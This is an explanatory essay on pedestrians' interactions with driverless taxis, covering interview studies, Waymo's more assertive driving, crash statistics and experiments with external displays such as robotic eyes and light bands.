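For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people who lived in American cities with driverless cars. Most came through a recruitment agency, and nine came through a Reddit forum about self-driving cars or through friends of its members. Of the 34 who gave figures for how often they met the cars on foot, 26 did so at least once a week. Participants in earlier studies were usually seeing such a car for the first time or imagining one.

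The researchers counted how many people brought up each topic.

| What interviewees reported | People, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Making eye contact with human drivers | 31 |
| Trying to make eye contact with an automated vehicle | 9 |
| Being more cautious around the cars | 19 |
| Waiting and letting the car go first | 17 |
| A car stopping to let someone go | 21 |
| A car keeping its speed and hitting or nearly hitting someone | 8 |
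| Not knowing what the car would do next | 18 |
| Feeling unsafe, or less safe than with human drivers | 25 |
| Feeling safe, or safer than with human drivers | 20 |

These counts are not rates, because the interviewees were answering open questions, and someone who didn't mention a car stopping for them may have seen many do so. The counts also include cyclists and drivers. A few of the near misses and collisions involved Teslas with a person in the driver's seat, who was asleep in one case.

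Experience with the cars affected interviewees differently. One person no longer worried about crossing, because the car "always slows down the same way". Another avoided crossing in front of the cars: "I'll wait for it to go versus crossing." This person normally made eye contact with drivers to check that they had noticed, which they couldn't do with a computer. Several others said much the same. Nordhoff and colleagues also found 20 people who were unsure whether the cars had detected them. Many of them encounter Waymo's driverless taxis, yet Waymo (2024) describes a roof display on its taxis with icons meant to tell pedestrians that the car is yielding.

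One interviewee had seen the cars stop "time and time again" and no longer worried about crossing in front of them. But the same person also described a car that turned from a main street into a side street, across their path as they jogged, without slowing or pausing. Pedestrians can also learn least from a car's braking at a turn like that.

Some people read the cars' movement just as they would a human driver's. One would be more likely to go in front of a car that was visibly slowing. Another thought the cars communicated only by "creeping or scooping ahead". Ten described people taking advantage of the cars' caution by cutting in or stepping out in front of them, as the game theorists had predicted.

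### More assertive cars

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has changed how its cars drive since the journal received Nordhoff and colleagues' paper in April 2024. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

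Waymo's cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as somebody else. Bindley describes one in San Francisco that pulled away from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. A resident had heard from a friend about another that slowed at an intersection without stopping completely. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop, and Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents.

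Marc Schreiber's account is the most relevant to pedestrians. He was in a crosswalk, and a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. "I was taken off guard," he told Bindley, and he guessed that the company had made the programming more aggressive. The car did yield to him, but Oregon's law would have required a driver to stay stopped until he had also cleared the next lane. Many human drivers don't wait that long either, but he had learned to expect more from this car.

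A software update can make what pedestrians have learned about a company's whole fleet out of date at once. Human drivers vary far more, but the mix of drivers on a given street changes slowly, so a pedestrian's sense of how likely they are to yield stays roughly right. The interviewee who trusted the cars because they always slowed in the same way was relying on behavior that the company could change overnight. If the new behavior is closer to how people drive, pedestrians may eventually find it easier to read, but they will have to learn it by crossing in front of the cars.

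### Why a low crash rate does not show that the cars yield

Streetsblog SF's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) reports on a study in which Waymo's driverless taxis had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, possibly because of differences in which crashes are reported to the police. Waymo also publishes its own comparison, covering 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025.

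Only one of the four outcomes in the game of Chicken is a crash, so crash figures don't measure how often cars yield. Neither a car that stops for everybody nor one that stops for nobody will hit a pedestrian who always waits at the kerb. The 17 interviewees who let driverless cars go first were helping to keep the crash rate low, whether or not the cars would have yielded. If the cars yielded less often and pedestrians responded by waiting more often, the crash figures might not change.

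Yielding can also add to a car's crash count. In August 2026, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo car in Denver that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that police cited the human driver for following too closely. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so a crash like this one counts against the car even though it was yielding. The incident in which a driverless car frightened the family, who jumped back onto the pavement, would not appear in any crash statistics.

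*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruption to emergency services. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 occasions in one school year when Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, in some cases while children were getting on or off. Waymo said it was voluntarily recalling the software. In January 2026 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child who was running.

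In the 19 school-bus cases, the cars failed to yield where the law is clear. But we can't work out a failure rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. Nineteen failures would be alarming in 50 encounters and much less so in 50,000, and human drivers pass stopped buses too.

A pedestrian may think a car nearly hit them even if it stopped in time. In August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. A Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her. Fisher said the car had nearly run her over, and Waymo said it would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Both accounts may be accurate. A car's software may calculate that it can brake late and still stop in time, but a parent in the road sees only how close the car is, and at 25 mph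 a car covers 4 metres in about a third of a second. If the car had begun slowing earlier, Fisher would have had a clearer sign that it was going to stop, even if it had stopped in the same place.

Researchers could post a decoy pedestrian at a corner, as in the 2003 Washington study, and count how many driverless taxis and human drivers stop. A hundred taxis would be enough to estimate the share that yield to within about ten percentage points. To find out whether pedestrians can tell what the cars will do, the researchers would also have to ask bystanders to predict, a few seconds ahead, whether each car will stop. A car that yields more often isn't necessarily easier to predict. Pedestrians could easily predict a car that never yielded, while the car that met the family of four seemed to the family to be yielding and then moved.

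London would be a good place to do this. Waymo planned to start a service there in late 2026 if the government approved, and Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* reports that its cars were learning to handle zebra crossings. In September 2026 the company was still testing without passengers, according to The Irish Times. Side roads are a harder case, because most turning drivers don't follow Rule H2. A driverless taxi that always followed the rule would surprise the driver behind it, and one that copied other drivers would leave most pedestrians waiting at the kerb. Observers could count its turns in the same way and compare the result with O'Toole and colleagues' figure for human drivers.

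## Eyes, text and lights on automated vehicles

An automated vehicle with no driver can carry an external display, such as a light, a line of text, a symbol or a pair of artificial eyes, to show people outside what it is doing. Carmakers began putting such displays on concept cars around 2015, and researchers took up the idea. *External human–machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) cites a survey that had found 70 designs by mid-2019. A display might have helped the family who waited 11 seconds beside a stationary car and had to jump back when it moved off. But they would have had to notice and understand it, and people in experiments have often failed to do one or the other.

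### Robotic eyes on a golf cart

The most literal substitute for a driver's look is a pair of eyes on the car. In *Eyes on a car* (2017), Chia-Ming Chang and colleagues tested a virtual car whose eyes turned to the pedestrian when it was going to stop. People made the correct crossing decision faster than with an ordinary car, and felt safer when the eyes looked at them.

A University of Tokyo team that included Chang later built the eyes, mounting two large remote-controlled ones on a golf cart and covering its windscreen to hide the driver. *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (University of Tokyo, 2022) describes the experiment. The team filmed the cart on a campus road with 360-degree cameras, because asking volunteers to step in front of it would have been dangerous. Nine women and nine men then watched the scenes in virtual reality. They imagined being in a hurry at a place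 with no traffic light or crosswalk, and in each of 40 trials they had three seconds to decide whether to cross.

In the four scenes, the cart either had eyes or did not, and it was going to either stop or drive on. The eyes looked at the participant if the cart was going to stop and away if it was not.

The men often made the dangerous error of crossing when the cart was not going to stop, but did so less when it had eyes. The women more often made the harmless error of waiting for a cart that was going to stop, and the eyes reduced that too. *These Silly Eyes May Make Self-Driving Cars Safer, Researchers Say* (Holderith, 2022) reports that the eyes cut the men's unsafe crossings by up to 64% but did not reduce the women's by a statistically significant amount.

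With nine people of each sex, one or two unusually bold men could produce much of that difference. The eyes may also have cut errors by the same proportion in both groups. If, without eyes, the men crossed wrongly in 50% of the dangerous scenes and the women, who seem to have been more careful from the start, in 20%, a 64% cut would bring the men down to 18% and the women to 7%. The women's smaller drop would be much harder to detect among nine people.

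The cart without eyes was also a weak comparison. According to the university, participants who saw no eyes did not know whether the cart had noticed them. They were largely guessing, so any signal that was always right would have improved their decisions. The experiment shows that people can use such a signal when it takes the form of eyes, but a plain lamp might have worked as well.

Some participants found the eyes cute and others found them creepy. According to the university, many men said the situation felt more dangerous when the eyes looked away. According to Holderith, most men said the direction of the eyes made no difference to their decision. If both accounts are right, some men may have been using the eyes without realising it.

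### Eyes on real vehicles

Gui, Toda and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Study on Pedestrians’ Thoughts toward a Car with Gazing Eyes*, put physical eyes on a real car and drove it around a public space without telling anyone what the eyes were for. They used a questionnaire to collect pedestrians' thoughts and find hypotheses worth testing, so the study doesn't show whether people crossed more safely. In the British hidden-driver study by Large and colleagues, some pedestrians gestured to the car. That study also tested human-like displays, and its preliminary findings favoured these displays.

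In *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles*, Morales Alvarez, de Miguel and colleagues (2020) measured how pedestrians behaved around a small driverless vehicle on a university campus in Madrid. The vehicle repeatedly drove a 30-metre route while people walked across its path, unaware that anyone was collecting data. Its screen was blank, showed red or green, or showed a pair of eyes that were open if the vehicle had detected a pedestrian and closed if it had not.

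Of 135 pedestrians, 43 never looked at the vehicle. This is what the other 92 did.

| Screen | Kept walking | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 17 | 3 |
| Green | 9 | 2 |
| Red | 25 | 1 |
| Open eyes | 11 | 1 |
| Closed eyes | 21 | 2 |

Nearly everyone walked on, whatever the screen showed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the trial could have detected only a very large effect, because only 12 people saw open eyes and 23 saw closed ones. Two of those 23 stopped, and 10 would have had to stop for the two groups to differ significantly by the researchers' test.

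Pedestrians crossed an average of 6.9 metres from the vehicle when it showed eyes and 6.1 metres when the screen was blank. The time to collision was 5.1 seconds with eyes and 7.3 without. Neither difference was significant. Distance also did not differ significantly between people who looked at the vehicle, which the researchers call eye contact, and people who did not.

These averages imply a vehicle moving at about walking pace, which people can easily avoid. At least one person understood the eyes well enough to remark that "the car is looking at you". But closed eyes are difficult to use as a warning, because a vehicle cannot react to somebody it has not detected. It has to show closed eyes by default, and most people who saw them ignored them.

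Another difficulty, Holderith points out, is that a pair of eyes can look at only one person at a time. People nearby may not know which of them it is. If people judge a car's gaze as loosely as a human's, then at 15 metres anyone within about a metre of the intended person could also feel that the car had noticed them.

*I am going this way* (Gui, Toda and colleagues, 2022) instead used eyes to show which direction a car was about to take. That would conflict with the golf cart's rule at the kind of junction where a signal would help most. When a car is about to turn into a side road, a pedestrian waiting to cross that road stands roughly where the car is heading. Eyes pointing that way mean "I will stop for you" under the golf cart's rule and "I am about to drive there" under the direction rule.

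### Four messages

The eyes on the golf cart signaled both that it had detected pedestrians and that it would stop. Designers can signal these separately, and most displays convey one or more of four messages.

| Message | What a human driver does instead | Example of a display | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| This car drives itself | Nothing | Slowly pulsing light band | People trust the car too much |
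| It has seen you | Looks or nods | The text "I SEE YOU" | The message was for somebody else |
| It is yielding | Brakes, or flashes the headlights | Brake light on the front | The car is yielding to somebody else |
| You may cross | Waves | The text "WALK" | Another vehicle does not stop |

A sign that a vehicle is driving itself is useful when someone is in the driver's seat, because it lets pedestrians know that the person's glance, or lack of one, is a poor guide to what the car will do. De Winter and Dodou add that someone on the phone in that seat would avoid a fine if the police knew that the car was driving itself. But the sign does not show whether the car will yield, and pedestrians may assume too much. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, cite a study in which some participants feared that people would trust a car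 marked as self-driving too much and pay it less attention.

A message that the car has seen them comes closest to what pedestrians want from a driver's look. In *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?*, Merat, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe a survey of 664 people in Greece, France and Switzerland who had encountered slow driverless vehicles, and who rated this message highest of those they might receive. In a virtual-reality experiment that de Winter and Dodou describe, a simulated car displayed "I SEE YOU" when people gestured that they wanted to cross. They stopped gesturing sooner because they knew the car had registered their gesture. In another experiment, the car responded to a pedestrian's thanks with "You're welcome", and people trusted it more.

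By Schelling's reasoning, this message also reduces the vehicle's bargaining power somewhat, because pedestrians no longer have to wait in case the car hasn't noticed them. A company that wants pedestrians to feel safe would accept this, but one that wants more assertive cars might prefer to leave people unsure whether they have been seen.

A message that an automated vehicle is yielding describes only the vehicle's own action, which it controls, but a message that a pedestrian may cross also depends on other traffic. A pedestrian walking at 1.1 metres per second needs about 6.4 seconds to cross two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, and a car coming the other way at 30 mph covers about 85 metres in that time. To tell the pedestrian that it is safe to cross, the automated vehicle would need to detect every vehicle within that distance, including any still hidden by a bend, and predict whether each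 would stop.

A lit "WALK" on an automated vehicle can lead a pedestrian into the path of other traffic. A human driver who waves a pedestrian across creates the same risk, but a wave looks like one person's offer. The lit word looks like a pedestrian signal, which pedestrians trust because it also stops the other traffic. A pedestrian the message was not meant for may also act on it. For these reasons, many specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines, advise against displays that tell pedestrians what to do.

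The argument for instructions is that people understand them. De Winter and Dodou cite several evaluations in which people processed "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" efficiently and with relatively little confusion, while other displays required training or experience. They add that an instruction could be safe, and would work like a pedestrian light, if the vehicle could establish that nothing else was coming.

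Text, however, is useless to someone who can't read the language, and it has to be large. *Understanding the Messages Conveyed by Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2019) cites a calculation that letters must be at least six inches (15 cm) tall to be readable from 100 feet (30 metres). A car at 25 mph covers that distance in under three seconds, and a pedestrian has to spend part of that time reading. People in the three-country survey preferred lights and beeps to text and speech.

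### One signal, two meanings

Lights avoid the problems of text, but people have to know what they mean. In a 2019 study at the University of Leeds, Lee and colleagues tested this with 20 people and ten signals. Some signals used a band of cyan light around the front and sides of a car, which pulsed quickly or slowly or filled up from one end. Others used a single lamp, a beep, flashing headlights, or the fast-pulsing band with a fast beep. The three messages were "I am giving way", "I will start moving" and "I am in automated mode". The researchers avoided "you may cross" because people might misread it or walk out in front of other traffic.

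In one task, participants looked at two virtual cars side by side and chose the one whose signal better conveyed a given message. In the other, they rated from 1 to 6 how well each signal conveyed each message. These are average ratings for half the signals.

| Signal | "I am giving way" | "I will start moving" | "I am in automated mode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-pulsing band | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
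| Fast-pulsing band with beep | 4.6 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Fast beep | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Flashing headlights | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Slow-pulsing band | 3.9 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

The fast-pulsing band with a beep was among the best-rated signals both for a car about to stay put and for one about to move. These are the two intentions that a pedestrian in front of a stationary car most needs to tell apart. If the car beside the family of four had started pulsing and beeping after 11 seconds, they still would not have known whether it was about to move.

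Flashing headlights did best in the direct comparisons of signals for "I am giving way", but their lead over the fast-pulsing band, with or without the beep, was not significant. Drivers already use their headlights this way, so the result suggests that people prefer signals they know.

A technical error lost some of the answers, so each rating comes from only 11 to 18 people. The average ratings for "I am giving way" did not differ significantly. Participants also saw the cars without any traffic situation. The researchers suspect that a fast pulse conveys only "I am about to change my behaviour", and that people work out the rest from what the car is doing. People would take the pulse to mean that an approaching car that is already slowing will stop, and that a stationary car will go.

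Lee et al. (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?*, conclude from earlier experiments that a light on an automated vehicle works best when it agrees with the vehicle's movement. They also report that displays make people start crossing sooner, particularly when the signal is already familiar, such as a flashing headlight.

Text and lights can be ambiguous when they don't show who is supposed to act. De Winter and Dodou list displays that people misunderstood because they could not tell whether the message described the car or told them what to do. "GO" could mean that the pedestrian should go or that the car is going. A red lamp could mean that the car is stopping, like a brake light, or that the pedestrian should stop. Some people thought the lights were sensors rather than signals.

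Several studies that de Winter and Dodou cite found that pedestrians got used to new displays after a few encounters. De Winter and Dodou wonder, though, whether pedestrians in a hurry or under stress would go back to their first interpretation.

### A display that people have learned to trust

Once people learn what a display means, they may stop checking whether it is right. Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested this with 60 people aged 18 to 35 in a walk-through simulator at Leeds. In each of 50 trials, an automated car came round a corner at 30 mph, and the participant decided whether to cross a single lane in front of it.

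The car carried a band of pulsing white light around its top edges and grille. The researchers first tried the design from the 2019 study, but made it brighter after some people in pilot tests did not notice it. They told participants what the light meant.

In the first 36 trials, the car yielded 24 times, and the light came on in 18 of those. It never came on when the car was going to drive past. People trusted the car more and entered the road earlier when the light was on.

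In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 30 mph and reached the participant 2.8 seconds later. When it passed, 35% of participants were on the road. In ordinary trials without the light, participants almost never stepped out in front of a car that did not yield.

The researchers excluded seven people from that last comparison for repeatedly walking out in front of cars that were not stopping, one of them in 17 of 18 trials. These seven evidently did not fear a virtual car, and some of the other participants may have been less careful than they would be on a street. With 53 people left, the share who would step out could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%, and even 22% would be far too high.

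Half of the participants had learned to expect the light one second before the car began to brake, and the other half one second after. The second group had always seen the car slowing before the light came on, so seeing it hold its speed when the light came on should have warned them, but they were not significantly less likely to step out than the first group. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that even the second group was watching the light more than the car.

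Their trust was reasonable by everyday standards, because the light had been right 18 times out of 18, but that is not nearly enough evidence for stepping in front of a car. A signal that misleads people one time in seven has about a 6% chance of being right 18 times in a row. It would take about 300 correct signals in a row to be 95% sure that the failure rate was below 1 in 100, the threshold in the simple game of Chicken, and about 30,000 for the stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000. No individual could gather that much evidence by crossing the road, so pedestrians would have to rely on testing by the manufacturer or a regulator.

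After the failure, people trusted the car less and found the situation riskier. The researchers point out that the same thing could happen in real traffic even if the light works properly. If a car lights up because it is going to stop for a pedestrian further down the road, a nearer pedestrian whom the car has not detected could think the signal is for them and step out.

### Whether displays add anything to braking

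Supporters of displays often argue that something must fill the driver's social role. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, write that replacing human drivers creates a "social interaction void", since driving involves dealing with other people as well as steering. Opponents reply that there is little to replace, because pedestrians mostly go by the vehicle's movement and rarely see the driver clearly. In a virtual-reality experiment that Merat and colleagues describe, people crossed in much the same way whether the approaching car had an attentive driver, a distracted one or none, though they reported different feelings about the risk.

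De Winter and Dodou offer a better argument for displays, which does not depend on drivers' eyes. An automated vehicle has a plan, so a display can show what the vehicle will do before it acts. In a 2019 experiment by de Clercq and colleagues, 28 people in virtual reality held a button while they felt safe to cross. A car started braking 35 metres away and stopped 7.5 metres short of them. All four displays, which included a smile, "WALK" and a brake light on the front, made people feel safe earlier than no display did. The effect was largest when the display changed with the car 50 metres away, before it had begun to slow.

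But a car that is already going to yield when it is 50 metres away could also start braking there. From 50 km/h, stopping 7.5 metres short of the pedestrian takes a deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared if braking starts at 35 metres, and 2.3 if it starts at 50. Braking early would delay the passengers by about a second and give them a gentler stop. The pedestrian would see the car already yielding and would not have to trust an announcement, which can be false, as the Leeds experiment shows.

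Early braking doesn't help people judge a car's intent when the car is slowing for a corner anyway or has already stopped. A light that came on only when the car was yielding to a pedestrian would help at the corner, and a distinct warning before the car moved off would help people in front of a stationary one. Most experiments have used one car approaching one person on a straight road, where braking is easiest to read.

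Even on a straight road, some people wait longer than they need to. Merat and colleagues report an experiment in which a car slowed for pedestrians waiting to cross. Pedestrians began 51% of crossings before the car started to slow, 18% while it was slowing and 31% only after it had stopped. A display could do little for the first group, who had taken a gap, but it might get the last group to cross sooner. In the same project's virtual-reality studies, projections on the ground, signal lamps and light bands all got people to start crossing earlier, with little difference between them. This suggests that the exact design matters less than having a signal people recognise.

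De Winter and Dodou cite a European study of 56 intersection crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them too. A display showing whom the vehicle had detected could in principle correct that mistake, but only if the pedestrian noticed that it had stayed dark. Better detection would let the car stop even for pedestrians who never look at the display.

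Carmakers could also signal a car's intent through its movement. In a study by Sripada and colleagues, 1,104 people watched animations of cars that drifted sideways in their lane to show that they would stop. A drift towards the pedestrian made people more likely to think that the car would stop, but the effect was small and few understood that the drift was a signal. Many thought that the car was avoiding them or had made a mistake. Like unfamiliar lights, unfamiliar movements have to be taught.

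### What people notice in real traffic

Participants nearly always say they want displays. In de Clercq's experiment, 23 of the 28 ranked the car without one last. Forke and colleagues asked 30 pedestrians who had encountered an automated shuttle in mixed traffic, and 17 called its display necessary, 8 helpful but unnecessary, and 5 unnecessary. Yet only 16 of the 30 said it had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict, and the other 14 noticed no difference. De Winter and Dodou describe both studies.

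On a real street, people may not notice the display. In 2019, Cefkin and colleagues tested a light strip on an automated vehicle in a busy city. Pedestrians often failed to notice it, though most of those interviewed liked the idea and said they would pay more attention once they were used to it. A hidden-driver study by Shutko and colleagues found that pedestrians looked at the car no more often when its display was on. De Winter and Dodou cite both studies as a reason to be cautious about results from headset studies, where participants have little else to look at.

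In a trial at an airport, Monzel and colleagues put front brake lights on 102 vehicles for three and a half months and questioned 197 staff who had encountered them. Staff rated how often they had positive and negative experiences with the lights on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). The averages were 3.35 for positive experiences and 1.99 for negative ones. People already know what a brake light means, and a front brake light shows only what the vehicle is doing. The findings may not apply in cities, though, because airport staff meet the same vehicles every day, while city pedestrians would see the lights on only some cars.

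### Several cars and several people

Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Highly Automated Vehicle (HAV) External Communication on Vulnerable Road User*, found that people had difficulty watching the light patterns of two vehicles at once. They often concentrated on the vehicle that seemed more dangerous. Some missed a brief change in one vehicle's pattern because they had turned to look at the other.

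A pedestrian can watch two braking cars with much less effort than two cars showing brief signals, because a car's speed is visible for as long as the car is in view. A signal that stays on would be easier to catch than one that lasts a second, but the pedestrian would still have to look at each car in turn.

Researchers have begun to study busier streets. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking in virtual reality to examine how displays interfere with crossing multi-lane streets, where a pedestrian watching one car's light may miss another car. *eHMI for All* (2026) shows the displays to pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of ordinary cars in virtual reality. A driver waiting to pull out may see a light meant for a pedestrian at the kerb and take it as an offer to go first.

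De Winter and Dodou describe a proposal for parked cars to warn pedestrians about approaching vehicles hidden from view. A warning is safer than permission to cross in one respect. If the system misses a vehicle, the pedestrian gets no message and still has reason to look, unless they have come to take silence as a sign that the road is clear.

### Standards, colours and the displays in use

The yielding icon on the roof of Waymo's driverless taxis shows only what the taxi itself is doing, so pedestrians still have to check the other lanes. It can reassure them only once the taxi has decided to yield. While the taxi is still approaching, a pedestrian who sees no icon cannot tell whether it has not detected them, has detected them but will go first, or has not yet decided. This may partly explain why some of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed were unsure whether the cars had detected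 them.

Pedestrians would learn displays more easily if every manufacturer used the same ones. In 2018 the international standards body ISO published ISO 23049, which suggests that displays should not instruct pedestrians. De Winter and Dodou found little else in it to guide a designer. It calls for signals that are "distinct and salient yet not distractive" without explaining how to achieve this, and gives almost no detail on what they should look like. It recommends visual signals in one place and leaves the choice between light and sound open in another.

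A shared standard would have to specify details as fine as the exact shade of a light. Red and green already have meanings in traffic, so many designers chose cyan, a blue-green that scored well for visibility and for being easy to tell apart from other lights. But people can confuse some shades of cyan with green, so a lamp meant to show only that a car is driving itself could look like permission to cross.

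In 2022, de Winter and Dodou thought researchers might never resolve such disagreements, and that the best solution might be no display at all. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still asks whether the field is "converging, diverging, or stalling". A pedestrian could learn what a pulsing light means on one company's taxis, then meet another company's taxi on which the same pulse means the car is about to move.
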